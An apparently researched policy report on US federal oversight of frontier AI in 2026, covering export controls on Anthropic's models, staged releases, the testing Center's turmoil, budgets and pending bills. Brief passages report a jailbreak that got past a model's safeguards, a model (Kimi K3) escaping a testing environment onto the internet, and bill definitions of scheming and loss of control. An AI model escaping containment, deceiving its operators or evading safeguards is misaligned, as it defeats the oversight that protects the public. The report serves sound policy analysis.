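BIS can send a company an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that certain transactions now need a licence. Commerce has often sent these letters to semiconductor companies about particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Lutnick used one to cover every foreign national.

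He cited two powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Under the Export Control Reform Act, Commerce can set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Under a BIS regulation, it can require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries. Lutnick told Amodei that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn.

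The controls affected people inside the United States because releasing controlled technology to a foreign national there can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. For example, sharing it with a German engineer working in Chicago on a temporary visa could count as an export to Germany.

Lutnick had not prohibited Anthropic from serving US citizens and permanent residents, who do not count as foreign. They lost access only because Anthropic could not separate them from other users in time. Anthropic has since updated its privacy policy to let it collect users' citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer. If a developer can screen its users when it receives a similar letter, most Americans might keep access.

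The weakest part of the legal case is the claim that using a model amounts to exporting it. Users send a question and get an answer, but never receive the model's weights. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to let BIS control remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought BIS lacked that power.

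Commerce could argue that access to a model is an export because foreign users can copy the model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unpersuasive. Giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program is not a deemed export, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) was more sympathetic in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calling the legal authority plausible but the facts murky.

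Foreign spies would plainly want a model that is good at hacking, but the military intelligence rule names specific countries, and Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using it to require a licence for every country. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, and Commerce withdrew the controls a week after Legion filed its case, so the government got what it wanted without having to defend its legal theory through to a court ruling.

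### What Anthropic had to do

Commerce published no criteria for lifting the controls. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

Anthropic promised the government earlier and wider access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the evaluators, computing power for research, and quick notice of serious jailbreaks. In his second letter, Lutnick also mentioned a commitment to work with the government on "releases", but did not explain it.

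Blocking the models probably did not protect anyone from the flaws Amazon had found. Anthropic reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but other companies can repeat the test.

A better reason for caution was that if outsiders could get past one safeguard within days, someone might soon find a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of Mythos's hacking abilities. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that no tester had found one, though it thought someone eventually would. Whether that possibility justified a recall depends on how much other defenses, such as monitoring accounts for misuse, would have limited the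 damage.

### Who decided

| Person or agency | Known part |
|---|---|
| Howard Lutnick, Commerce Secretary | Signed both letters and announced the end of the controls |
| BIS, under Jeffrey Kessler | Runs export controls; Lutnick credited it with the final risk evaluation |
| The Center, under Chris Fall | Tested the safeguards and held technical meetings |
| Scott Bessent, Treasury Secretary | Heard Amazon's concerns; later pressed Commerce to help restore access |
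| Susie Wiles, White House chief of staff | Helped reopen talks with Anthropic; pressed Commerce alongside Bessent |
| Sean Cairncross, National Cyber Director | Joined the discussions and held his own technical meetings |
| Ryan Baasch, National Economic Council | Pushed for terms friendlier to industry |
| Department of Energy | None known |

The descriptions of most of these roles come from unnamed sources in Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Axios also reported that Cairncross thought Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency.

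Kessler told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said this was the job of another part of Commerce and named the Center.

That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that the Center's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". If both accounts are right, Commerce blocked a model whose safeguards its own testers rated highly. The testers may have reached that view only after 12 June, or may have thought even a small gap mattered in such a capable model.

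Transformer's simpler explanation is that the Center had little influence. The Center seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities, but others made the decision. Outsiders cannot check what the Center found, because it had stopped publishing its assessments. The companies' reports on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 list several weaknesses found by Britain's AI Security Institute but none found by the Center.

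Energy had no visible part, partly because Commerce acted through an is-informed letter. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review export licence applications, but Kessler said that an is-informed letter does not need their sign-off. Energy would have had a formal role if Anthropic had applied for a licence, but the company negotiated instead, and Lutnick changed the rules by letter. Anthropic's list of the agencies it worked with does not name Energy either, although it ends with unnamed "national security agencies".

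### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), the company said that, at the government's request, it was starting with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It added that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others.

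The request followed concerns at the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. Officials would approve customers one by one to give intelligence agencies time to look for threats. Based on its own tests, OpenAI had rated the model below its highest cyber risk level. The model found bugs in the software behind two major web browsers but did not produce a complete working attack by itself.

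Commerce is not known to have sent OpenAI an export-control letter. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch. Ten days later, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) described the government as dictating which companies could use new models from both developers.

### Is this licensing?

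Some people in the industry had feared this outcome before Trump signed the order. In May he called off a signing ceremony about three hours before it was due, after a call from his former AI adviser David Sacks. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks passed on concerns that voluntary review could turn into licensing. The draft already ruled out mandatory licensing, and Trump kept that clause in the final order.

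The administration's position rests on that clause. Companies choose whether to offer a model for review, and Kessler told the House committee that the order was the current framework. But when Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward, Kessler, who heads the export-control agency BIS, replied that companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", which gives them good reason to volunteer.

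In October, Conner (2026) described the result as a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, an article for the legal site Lawfare. Conner pointed out that, because the framework was still secret, outsiders did not know whether companies could share models with foreign governments. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Conner argued at length that no single step had created a licensing regime, but that the government now set the standards, chose who got early access and decided when a company could release a model to the public.

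Conner works for a liberal think tank, but some on the right agree. On the day OpenAI limited its release, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order an involuntary approval system in practice.

The two cases support the argument to different degrees. Anthropic literally needed a licence. As far as anyone knows, OpenAI was free to refuse the government's request, but it had seen a competitor lose its best product two weeks earlier. No developer is known to have refused such a request, so it is unclear whether BIS would act against one that did, or whether a court would allow it.

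"Licensing" therefore fairly describes the government's power over these releases, but it makes the process sound more orderly than it was. Applicants for an ordinary licence can usually read the criteria and find out how to appeal, whereas Anthropic had 90 minutes and a letter that gave no details of the security concern.

Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to block a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Anthropic also accepts this in principle. Both want Congress to write the procedure into law, and Conner wants it to include public disclosure and court review.

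### A tester and an enforcer under one secretary

The Center asks companies for things they would normally hide from a regulator, such as models without safeguards and details of known weaknesses. BIS could use this information to justify another letter, and no public rule prohibits this.

Companies could respond by sharing less with the Center. Anthropic had cooperated before the launch, and Commerce still blocked its model three days later, so other developers might conclude that early testing offers little protection. They might submit models later or withhold awkward findings until they have fixes, and the Center would then learn about weaknesses too late to help.

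So far, though, the threat seems to have led companies to share more. Anthropic promised the government wider access, and OpenAI showed officials its plans before launching. The warning about Fable 5 also came from Amazon, so Anthropic could not have avoided the episode by limiting its dealings with the Center. But companies that cooperate out of fear tend to supply little beyond what officials request, and officials often don't know to ask for the most useful information about a new model.

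American aviation deals with a similar problem by separating the two jobs. Pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before passing the reports to the Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish them. This would be harder to arrange for AI testing, because so few companies build the most capable models that a report without names would be easy to trace. Some members of Congress have discussed moving the Center out of Commerce.

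A smaller change would be a written rule on when BIS may use the Center's results and how much weight it must give them. At present, BIS could use a bad result to help block a model, but a good result does not seem to have protected Anthropic.

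## April to December 2026: the White House takes closer control of the Commerce center

During the dispute over Anthropic's models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was already sharing control of his AI testing unit with the White House. Around April 2026, he had invited Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to help manage the unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, hereafter "the Center"). The invitation became public in October, when a senior Commerce official told the news site The Information about it, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

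Lutnick did not need to ask Congress, because no statute created the Center or specifies who should run it. Over the next six months, the White House reportedly removed one of the Center's directors, told it to stop publishing its reviews of AI models and planned to move three of its senior officials out of Commerce.

### Three leaders in four months

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the director's job in April after four days. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), wrote to Lutnick on 13 August that many people blamed the administration's hostility toward Anthropic for Burns's departure (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).

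That explanation is plausible, since Trump had ordered agencies earlier that year to phase out Anthropic's technology. Burns might also have had a conflict of interest when the Center tested the company's models. But agencies usually handle such conflicts by keeping the person out of particular cases, and officials could have spotted this one before they hired Burns.

Chris Fall took over the same month and resigned in July. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that Fall's appointment had always been temporary and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. Khanna, however, cited press reports that the White House had forced Fall out too. Both accounts could be partly true if the White House made a temporary director leave sooner than planned.

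Commerce expected to announce a successor within weeks. But the Center still had no permanent director on 8 November, almost 16 weeks after Fall's resignation became public, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

Raman, a former engineering dean at Purdue University, became the Center's acting director in July. He had taken office as NIST's director only on 30 June, so he had to learn two jobs at once. The lack of a permanent director also affects other agencies, because the 2024 agreement between Energy and Commerce named the Center's director as Commerce's coordinator, and the Center chairs the interagency taskforce on testing AI models. An acting director can fill both roles, but Energy officials may hesitate to make long-term plans with someone who could be replaced at any time.

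### The order to stop publishing

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the Center to pause public reports on its reviews of AI models. Cairncross was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised the Journal's article. The pause was to last while the administration carried out Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed a week earlier. Officials were increasingly worried that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

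Neither reason clearly justifies a long pause. Officials finished the order's framework for reviewing new models around the start of August but did not publish it. They could argue that they are still implementing the order whenever they review models, but then the pause has no obvious end.

The danger of misuse is a better reason for withholding particular results than for withholding whole reports. A list of the exact software flaws a model found could help an attacker, but an overall score reveals much less. In 2024, for example, the Center's British counterpart published its hacking scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but withheld its biology results.

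Administration officials also disagreed among themselves. According to Gizmodo, some thought Trump's order gave a new group work that the Center was already doing. The Journal described the order as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The Center had to stop publishing but was expected to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda, but did not explain why the Center had to stop publishing.

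OpenAI, whose models the Center tests, had called for a stronger Center the week before the Journal's report. A favourable government review is useful to a company, especially if customers can read it, although a company might also be expected to welcome less publicity about its weaknesses.

According to press reports, the Center had also removed documentation about its model-testing agreements with technology companies, a change Khanna's letter cites. The removal would not have ended the agreements, and Anthropic was still working with the Center's testers in June. But outsiders would have found it harder to learn what the companies had promised. Khanna asked Lutnick to justify, by 1 September, the removal, the publication halt and the two directors' departures.

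### What the Center published anyway

The halt was not complete. The Center's page on the NIST website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model. Z.ai released the model a week after the Journal reported the halt, so the Center must have finished the assessment after that report.

In July the Center and the UK AI Security Institute published their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. The model did much worse than the best US models on a simulated attack, but the testers found that its safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting" to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations, as quoted in Khanna's letter.

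That second finding matters less for an open-weight model, because people who download the model can often remove its safeguards. Its underlying abilities are therefore a better guide to the long-term danger. Still, an attacker using Kimi K3 might not even need to remove the safeguards.

In August, Kimi K3 got out of a testing environment and reached the open internet while outside researchers were measuring its performance. The researcher who reported the incident said the model would pursue a goal "by any means necessary", according to Khanna's letter. Public assessments can help prevent accidents like this, because a tester who has read that a model readily attempts cyberattacks has good reason to isolate it more carefully.

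These two assessments suggest that the halt mainly affected reports on American models. It may also have affected what the reports on Chinese models say about propaganda and censorship. Khanna cited a press report that the Center had stopped publishing results on those topics, even though the White House had told it in the AI Action Plan to publish them "as appropriate".

Security concerns seem an unlikely reason for leaving out the count of party talking points, because the Center published hacking scores, which are more sensitive. In the case of Kimi K3, the testers may simply not have had time for other tests, since the joint assessment was preliminary and covered only cyber tasks.

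Companies can also make results public, as Scale AI did with its DualChem scores in October. But Scale chose what to publish, so this is a poor substitute for a government report on a particular model.

ABC News contrasted the Center with the federal agency that crash-tests cars, which shares its data with the public. The comparison is imperfect because published AI test results, unlike crash-test data, could help someone cause harm. But AI users, like car buyers, cannot easily test a product's safety themselves. Without the Center's reports, they must rely mostly on the developer and on foreign institutes.

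### A third name

After Trump signed his renaming order on 29 September 2026, the Center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change had happened by 12 October, when Reuters used the new name.

Unlike the 2025 renaming, this one did not change the Center's tasks. The Center's older reports still have "CAISI" in their titles, so anyone looking for its work has to search under both the new name and "CAISI", and under "AISI" for anything from before June 2025.

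The new name could give the wrong impression of the Center's work. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human abilities in nearly every field, while the Center tests whatever models companies have built. Kratsios's draft of a new legal definition was due by 28 November. If Congress adopted the new definition, it could change the scope of NIST's statutory AI work, which depends partly on the existing definition of AI.

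### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, five days after the renaming order, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's work on AI. Its leader is Jay Clayton, who became Director of National Intelligence on 3 August, according to his office. The Force reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

News reports name eight members. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the first four in the table, and Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) adds the other four. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) also lists Vance and Bessent.

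| Member | Connection to AI testing |
|---|---|
| Jay Clayton, Director of National Intelligence | Has several tasks under Trump's June memorandum on AI and national security |
| Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | Heads an agency that can sue companies for deceiving consumers |
| Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer | Works for the department that includes the National Security Agency (NSA) |
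| Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management | Heads the agency that oversees federal hiring |
| Vice President JD Vance | No specific role known |
| The defense secretary | Heads the department that includes the NSA |
| Scott Bessent, Treasury Secretary | Shared responsibility for designing the classified cyber benchmark |
| David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser | Warned Trump in May that voluntary review could turn into licensing |

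The reports differ on who leads the group. Ruberry described Clayton and Ferguson as joint heads, while The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) said four people would lead it.

None of the eight comes from Commerce or Energy, though the published lists may be incomplete. Lutnick's absence is surprising, because he had signed the letters that blocked Anthropic's models in June and his department contains the main civilian testing unit. Energy has an indirect connection to the Force through its intelligence office, which belongs to the group of agencies that Clayton heads, but Commerce has no equivalent. Kratsios and Cairncross, who were already helping to manage the Center, are not among the eight either.

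The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. If that period runs from the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027. It could recommend a new division of testing among the agencies, though the Force has no known member from either of the two departments that did most of the work until 2026. The Force plans to consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, among others.

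Trump did not say what powers the Force would have, but it may not need many, because its members already run powerful agencies. Ferguson's position could become important for the voluntary safety accord that AI companies signed in September. Trump had asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", but the administration has not said how it will check whether they comply, according to ABC News. The Federal Trade Commission might be able to sue a company that publicly promised certain tests and then didn't do them. The Center could help show whether the company had kept its promise, but it has no power to punish a company for breaking one.

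The Force's harder task may be settling arguments within the administration. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) described the Cabinet as "fiercely divided" over AI. Cairncross and Bessent reportedly disagreed over the Anthropic dispute in June, and of the two, only Bessent is known to have a seat on the Force.

By 8 November the White House was saying that Trump had formally established the Force. He had also asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a separate group, for a report on AI's risks. At least two groups are therefore studying the subject for the president, in addition to the agencies that test the models.

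### Moving the Center's officials to the White House

On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the Center's senior officials, whom it did not name, to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. According to Reuters, a White House official said coordination problems with Commerce had shown that the Center's leadership should be closer to where the White House makes its AI decisions.

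The official did not describe those problems, but one obvious candidate is that Commerce's explanation for blocking Anthropic's models in June was hard to reconcile with what Anthropic said the Center's testers had found. If the people who made the decision had worked more closely with the testers, they might at least have agreed on what the tests showed.

The best argument for the move is that White House officials could raise the Center's findings before anyone made a decision. Some supporters also think the division would become more prominent and perhaps get more money, according to ABC News.

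Critics worry that the White House could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told reporters that the hope was to have "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" making policy.

Keeping the officials at Commerce would only partly solve that problem, because Lutnick is also a political appointee and the Center had to stop publishing while it was still formally under him. The publication halt probably matters more than where the officials work. If the Center published its results, outsiders could compare them with the White House's decisions and ask about any differences. Without them, outsiders would struggle to notice if someone at Commerce or the White House had softened a finding.

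It is unclear whether all three officials have moved. On 8 November, ABC News cited two former government officials who said the Center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement. "Informally" suggests that the Center's staff still work for Commerce on paper while taking direction from the White House. If so, Lutnick remains formally responsible for tests he may not control.

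The arrangement could help the Department of Energy settle disputes with Commerce sooner. Their 2024 agreement has no procedure for doing so, and officials who already report to the White House could get an answer there. But Cairncross's main responsibility is cybersecurity, and Energy has no known representative in the new arrangement. If the Center has to choose between another hacking test and a biology test that Energy's scientists want, the hacking test now has a more powerful supporter.

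## 2024 to December 2026: budgets, and bills to fix the division in law

The Commerce Department's AI testing unit, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, or "the Center"), had about $15 million to spend in fiscal 2026, a small budget for testing the products of some of the world's richest companies. Since 2024, members of Congress have proposed bills to give the testing more money and legal force, at first mainly through the Department of Energy and more recently through Commerce. Congress has not passed any of them.

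### What each side has to spend

Published figures for the Center range from $10 million to $55 million a year, mainly because some writers count all of NIST's AI work. The spending bill that Congress passed in January 2026 gave NIST $1.85 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 CJS Bill Summary and Highlights*. In the accompanying statement, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, appropriators directed "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement science and "up to" $10 million to expanding that work through the Center.

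*NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* (Cummings, 2026) first gives the Center's funding as the full $55 million, but later as only $10 million, the same as in the two previous years.

The other $5 million comes from a $10 million loan, spread over two years, that the Center received from the Technology Modernization Fund, according to Transformer. The fund lends agencies money to upgrade their technology. A loan is a poor way to pay permanent staff, because it runs out and agencies normally have to repay at least part of it.

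| Work | Money | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| The Center | About $15 million in fiscal 2026 | $10 million from Congress and half of the loan |
| NIST's other AI research | At least $45 million in fiscal 2026 | The rest of the $55 million |
| UK AI Security Institute | Just under $90 million a year | An estimate, from Transformer's report that it has almost six times the Center's funding |
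| Energy's Genesis Mission | $293 million | Using AI for science |
| Energy's tests of companies' models | No known public figure | Nuclear, chemical and biological testing |

The British institute also has more than three times the Center's staff, so it has somewhat less than twice as much money per employee. The Center has a small but well-regarded staff. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on making models behave as intended.

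In December 2025, NIST put $20 million into two other AI centers with MITRE, one for manufacturing and one for cyber defense, according to Cummings. That is twice what Congress gave the Center for a year.

The Genesis figure also comes from Cummings, and it is a poor guide to what Energy spends on testing. The weapons laboratories can pay for tests out of larger budgets, as Los Alamos did for most of its biology study with OpenAI. A laboratory can therefore start testing without waiting for Congress, but it can also end it without Congress noticing. Commerce had less freedom with the Center in fiscal 2026 because it needed the appropriations committees' approval to cut programs listed in the statement.

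Presidents have often assigned AI work to agencies without providing money for it. For example, the Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested fiscal 2027 funds for the software-flaw clearinghouse in Trump's June 2026 order.

The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* would provide $77.3 billion, $670 million less than the year before. The Center's $10 million is about 0.01% of that, so the total is of little use in judging its prospects. The annual defense bill has not settled the division either. The version enacted in December 2025 required the Pentagon to set up a team to assess the AI models it uses, a different job from testing companies' models before release.

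### The bills side by side

| Bill | Who would test | Power over companies | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy AI Act (2024) | Energy, consulting Commerce, the NSA and others | None in its AI risk program | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Energy | Must take part in testing; fines of at least $1 million a day | Referred to the Senate Commerce Committee |
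| AI Security and Innovation Act (2026) | The Center | Testing stays voluntary | Approved by the House Science Committee |
| Great American AI Act (2026) | Private auditors licensed by the Center, which would leave NIST but stay in Commerce | Must have a licensed auditor | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act (2026), revised version | Private organisations under a new Commerce regulator | Government can block dangerous models | Proposed without its original Republican co-leader |
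| MONITOR Act (2026) | Private organisations under a new Commerce regulator | Approval required before release | Introduced on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act (2026) | Government evaluators inside companies | Mandatory safety standards; government can block releases | Discussion draft |

### Energy as the tester

Senator Joe Manchin's 2024 bill, the *Department of Energy AI Act*, would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years, though Congress would still have had to provide the money through a separate appropriations bill. Most of the program was for using AI in science, energy and national security. It included at least eight research hubs at the national laboratories, each with at least $30 million a year, which is twice the Center's current funding.

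The bill also included a program to evaluate and reduce AI risks. Energy would have started by classifying those risks, including help with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, malicious software, deception of human operators, and actions that conflict with human intentions. Several of these fall under cybersecurity and autonomy, which Energy and Commerce assigned to Commerce in their August 2024 memorandum of understanding (MOU). But the program would not have given Energy the power to demand a company's model.

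Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed that power a year later. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would give Energy 90 days to open an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. It covers any system trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and would work as follows:

1. A developer's duties begin when it takes steps to start a training run of that size. They also apply to anyone who owns or substantially modifies such a system for commercial use.
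2. The developer must take part in the program. If Energy asks, it must hand over the code, training data, model weights and details of how it trained the system.
3. Energy offers classified tests, including attempts by red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers. Where feasible, it also arranges independent assessments and blind tests.
4. Energy gives the developer a formal report on the risks it found and recommends ways to contain them.
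5. The developer can release the system if it has met its duties to take part and hand over material.

The last step is weak because the ban on release applies only to developers that refuse to cooperate, and the bill sets no safety standard that a model must meet. Suppose a developer gives Energy everything it requests, and the tests show that its model could help someone shut down a power grid. Energy would have to report the danger to the developer, but the developer could still release the model.

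If Brackwater refused to cooperate, it would owe at least $1 million for each day of the violation. Ten days would cost as much as Congress gave the Center for a year. A full year would cost at least $365 million. The largest developers could afford that, but the bill sets no maximum penalty. Releasing an open-source model without taking part in the program would also be a violation. Brackwater could still use its model internally without violating the release ban, since "deploy" means giving access to someone outside the company, but it would have to take part in the program.

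Energy would look for signs of incidents including loss of control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries or terrorists, threats to infrastructure, and "scheming", in which a system deceives its operators about its abilities or aims. It would also look for signs of serious damage to civil liberties, competition and labor markets, subjects in which weapons laboratories have little experience.

Some of the definitions are too broad. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case where a system behaves contrary to its instructions, so a chatbot that writes 120 words when asked for 100 would qualify. The Department of Energy could focus on serious cases, but clearer wording would make the results easier to compare.

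The size threshold could also become outdated if more efficient methods let a developer build a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The Department of Energy could propose a new definition, but only a joint resolution of Congress could put it into effect.

The program is partly a way to design a permanent system. Within 360 days, Energy would have to send Congress a plan based on its tests, with recommendations on standards, licensing and monitoring of AI hardware, and update it every year. Energy would also have to develop options, including possible nationalisation, for managing artificial superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

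Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) objected that compulsory disclosure with penalties would already amount to regulation, and predicted that the program would grow into an active regulator. It also noted that the bill provides no new money. This is a serious weakness, because Energy would have to test every covered system with staff and computers it already uses for other work. The bill does not require Energy to consult Commerce or the NSA, so companies could face overlapping tests from all three.

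The bill tracker Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists no action since the Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day of its introduction. That committee oversees NIST, but another oversees most of Energy, which may have hurt the bill's chances. The idea reappeared in a 2026 draft bill from the Office of Sen. Blackburn, which has sections with the same titles as Hawley and Blumenthal's main provisions. Blackburn, a Republican, had also cosponsored the U.S. Senate's *S. 3952* (2026), a bipartisan bill on AI standards.

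### Commerce as the tester

The least ambitious Commerce bill is among those that have advanced furthest. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the Center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer calls it the AI Security and Innovation Act. If it became law, a future commerce secretary could no longer close the Center with a press statement, and greater stability might make it easier to recruit staff.

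The bill would raise the Center's funding to $20 million. Lawmakers wanted to authorise more, but a House rule barred them from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, told Transformer that with $20 million the Center could do its current work "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, went further in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that would authorise $100 million for the Center. Trahan wrote that Mythos's hacking abilities had motivated her to support the bill, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The commerce secretary would appoint the Center's director, who would oversee assessments of American and competitors' systems, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

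One section of the draft would take the Center out of NIST but keep it in Commerce. It would license private organisations to audit AI models. A developer would have to hire a licensed auditor but could ignore the auditor's recommendations. The government's own testing program would remain voluntary, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

The draft would also have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. Most Democrats found this too broad, which left the draft with almost no chance of passing in this Congress. Its sponsors then tried to pass parts of it separately. On 23 July they and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would require developers to publish information about their models,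 hire independent auditors and report serious incidents, with duties that vary by company size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the new version with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a draft by two House Democrats and one House Republican. The bills differ considerably, but all three would create a regulator in Commerce and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

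- **FRONTIER** has no binding federal safety standards. Private organisations would evaluate the models.
- **MONITOR** also uses private evaluators but requires approval before a model's release. It would put into law much of what critics already describe as licensing by the Trump administration.
- **SAFE** would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, including the company's own staff. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against other people.

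Under the SAFE draft, the Center could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep people meaningfully involved in developing them. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let the Center ban fully automated AI research. The commerce secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to stop a model, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

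The SAFE sponsors want outside oversight because, in Representative Sara Jacobs's words, "No industry gets to police itself". But their draft would require many more staff than the Center now has. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year, including office space and benefits, a $15 million budget would pay for 50 people and leave nothing for computers. Placing ten evaluators at each of the five leading developers that have agreements with the Center would use all of it. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the sponsors' plans for safety rules, incident reports and civil penalties, but gives no funding amount.

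FRONTIER and MONITOR avoid some of that cost by using private evaluators. But if developers choose and pay the evaluators, the evaluators have a reason to be lenient to keep their clients. A regulator that can withdraw an evaluator's licence can reduce this problem, but it needs enough experts of its own to recognise a bad evaluation.

### Prospects in Congress

House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, had pushed for a committee vote on the FRONTIER Act that month. After an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, he also wanted to add rules on containing models to the bill (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

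Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft Senate bill that would require AI companies to take reasonable care to prevent harm, but would also override state AI laws. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles for regulating AI and called for a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Anthropic had also been circulating a bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it is now.

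Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act with one month left, so it is best read as a proposal for the next Congress, which Democrats will control. SAFE is the only one of the three December proposals with formal support from both parties, but only one Republican backs it. That is a weak basis for a compromise with President Trump, who could veto any of the three.

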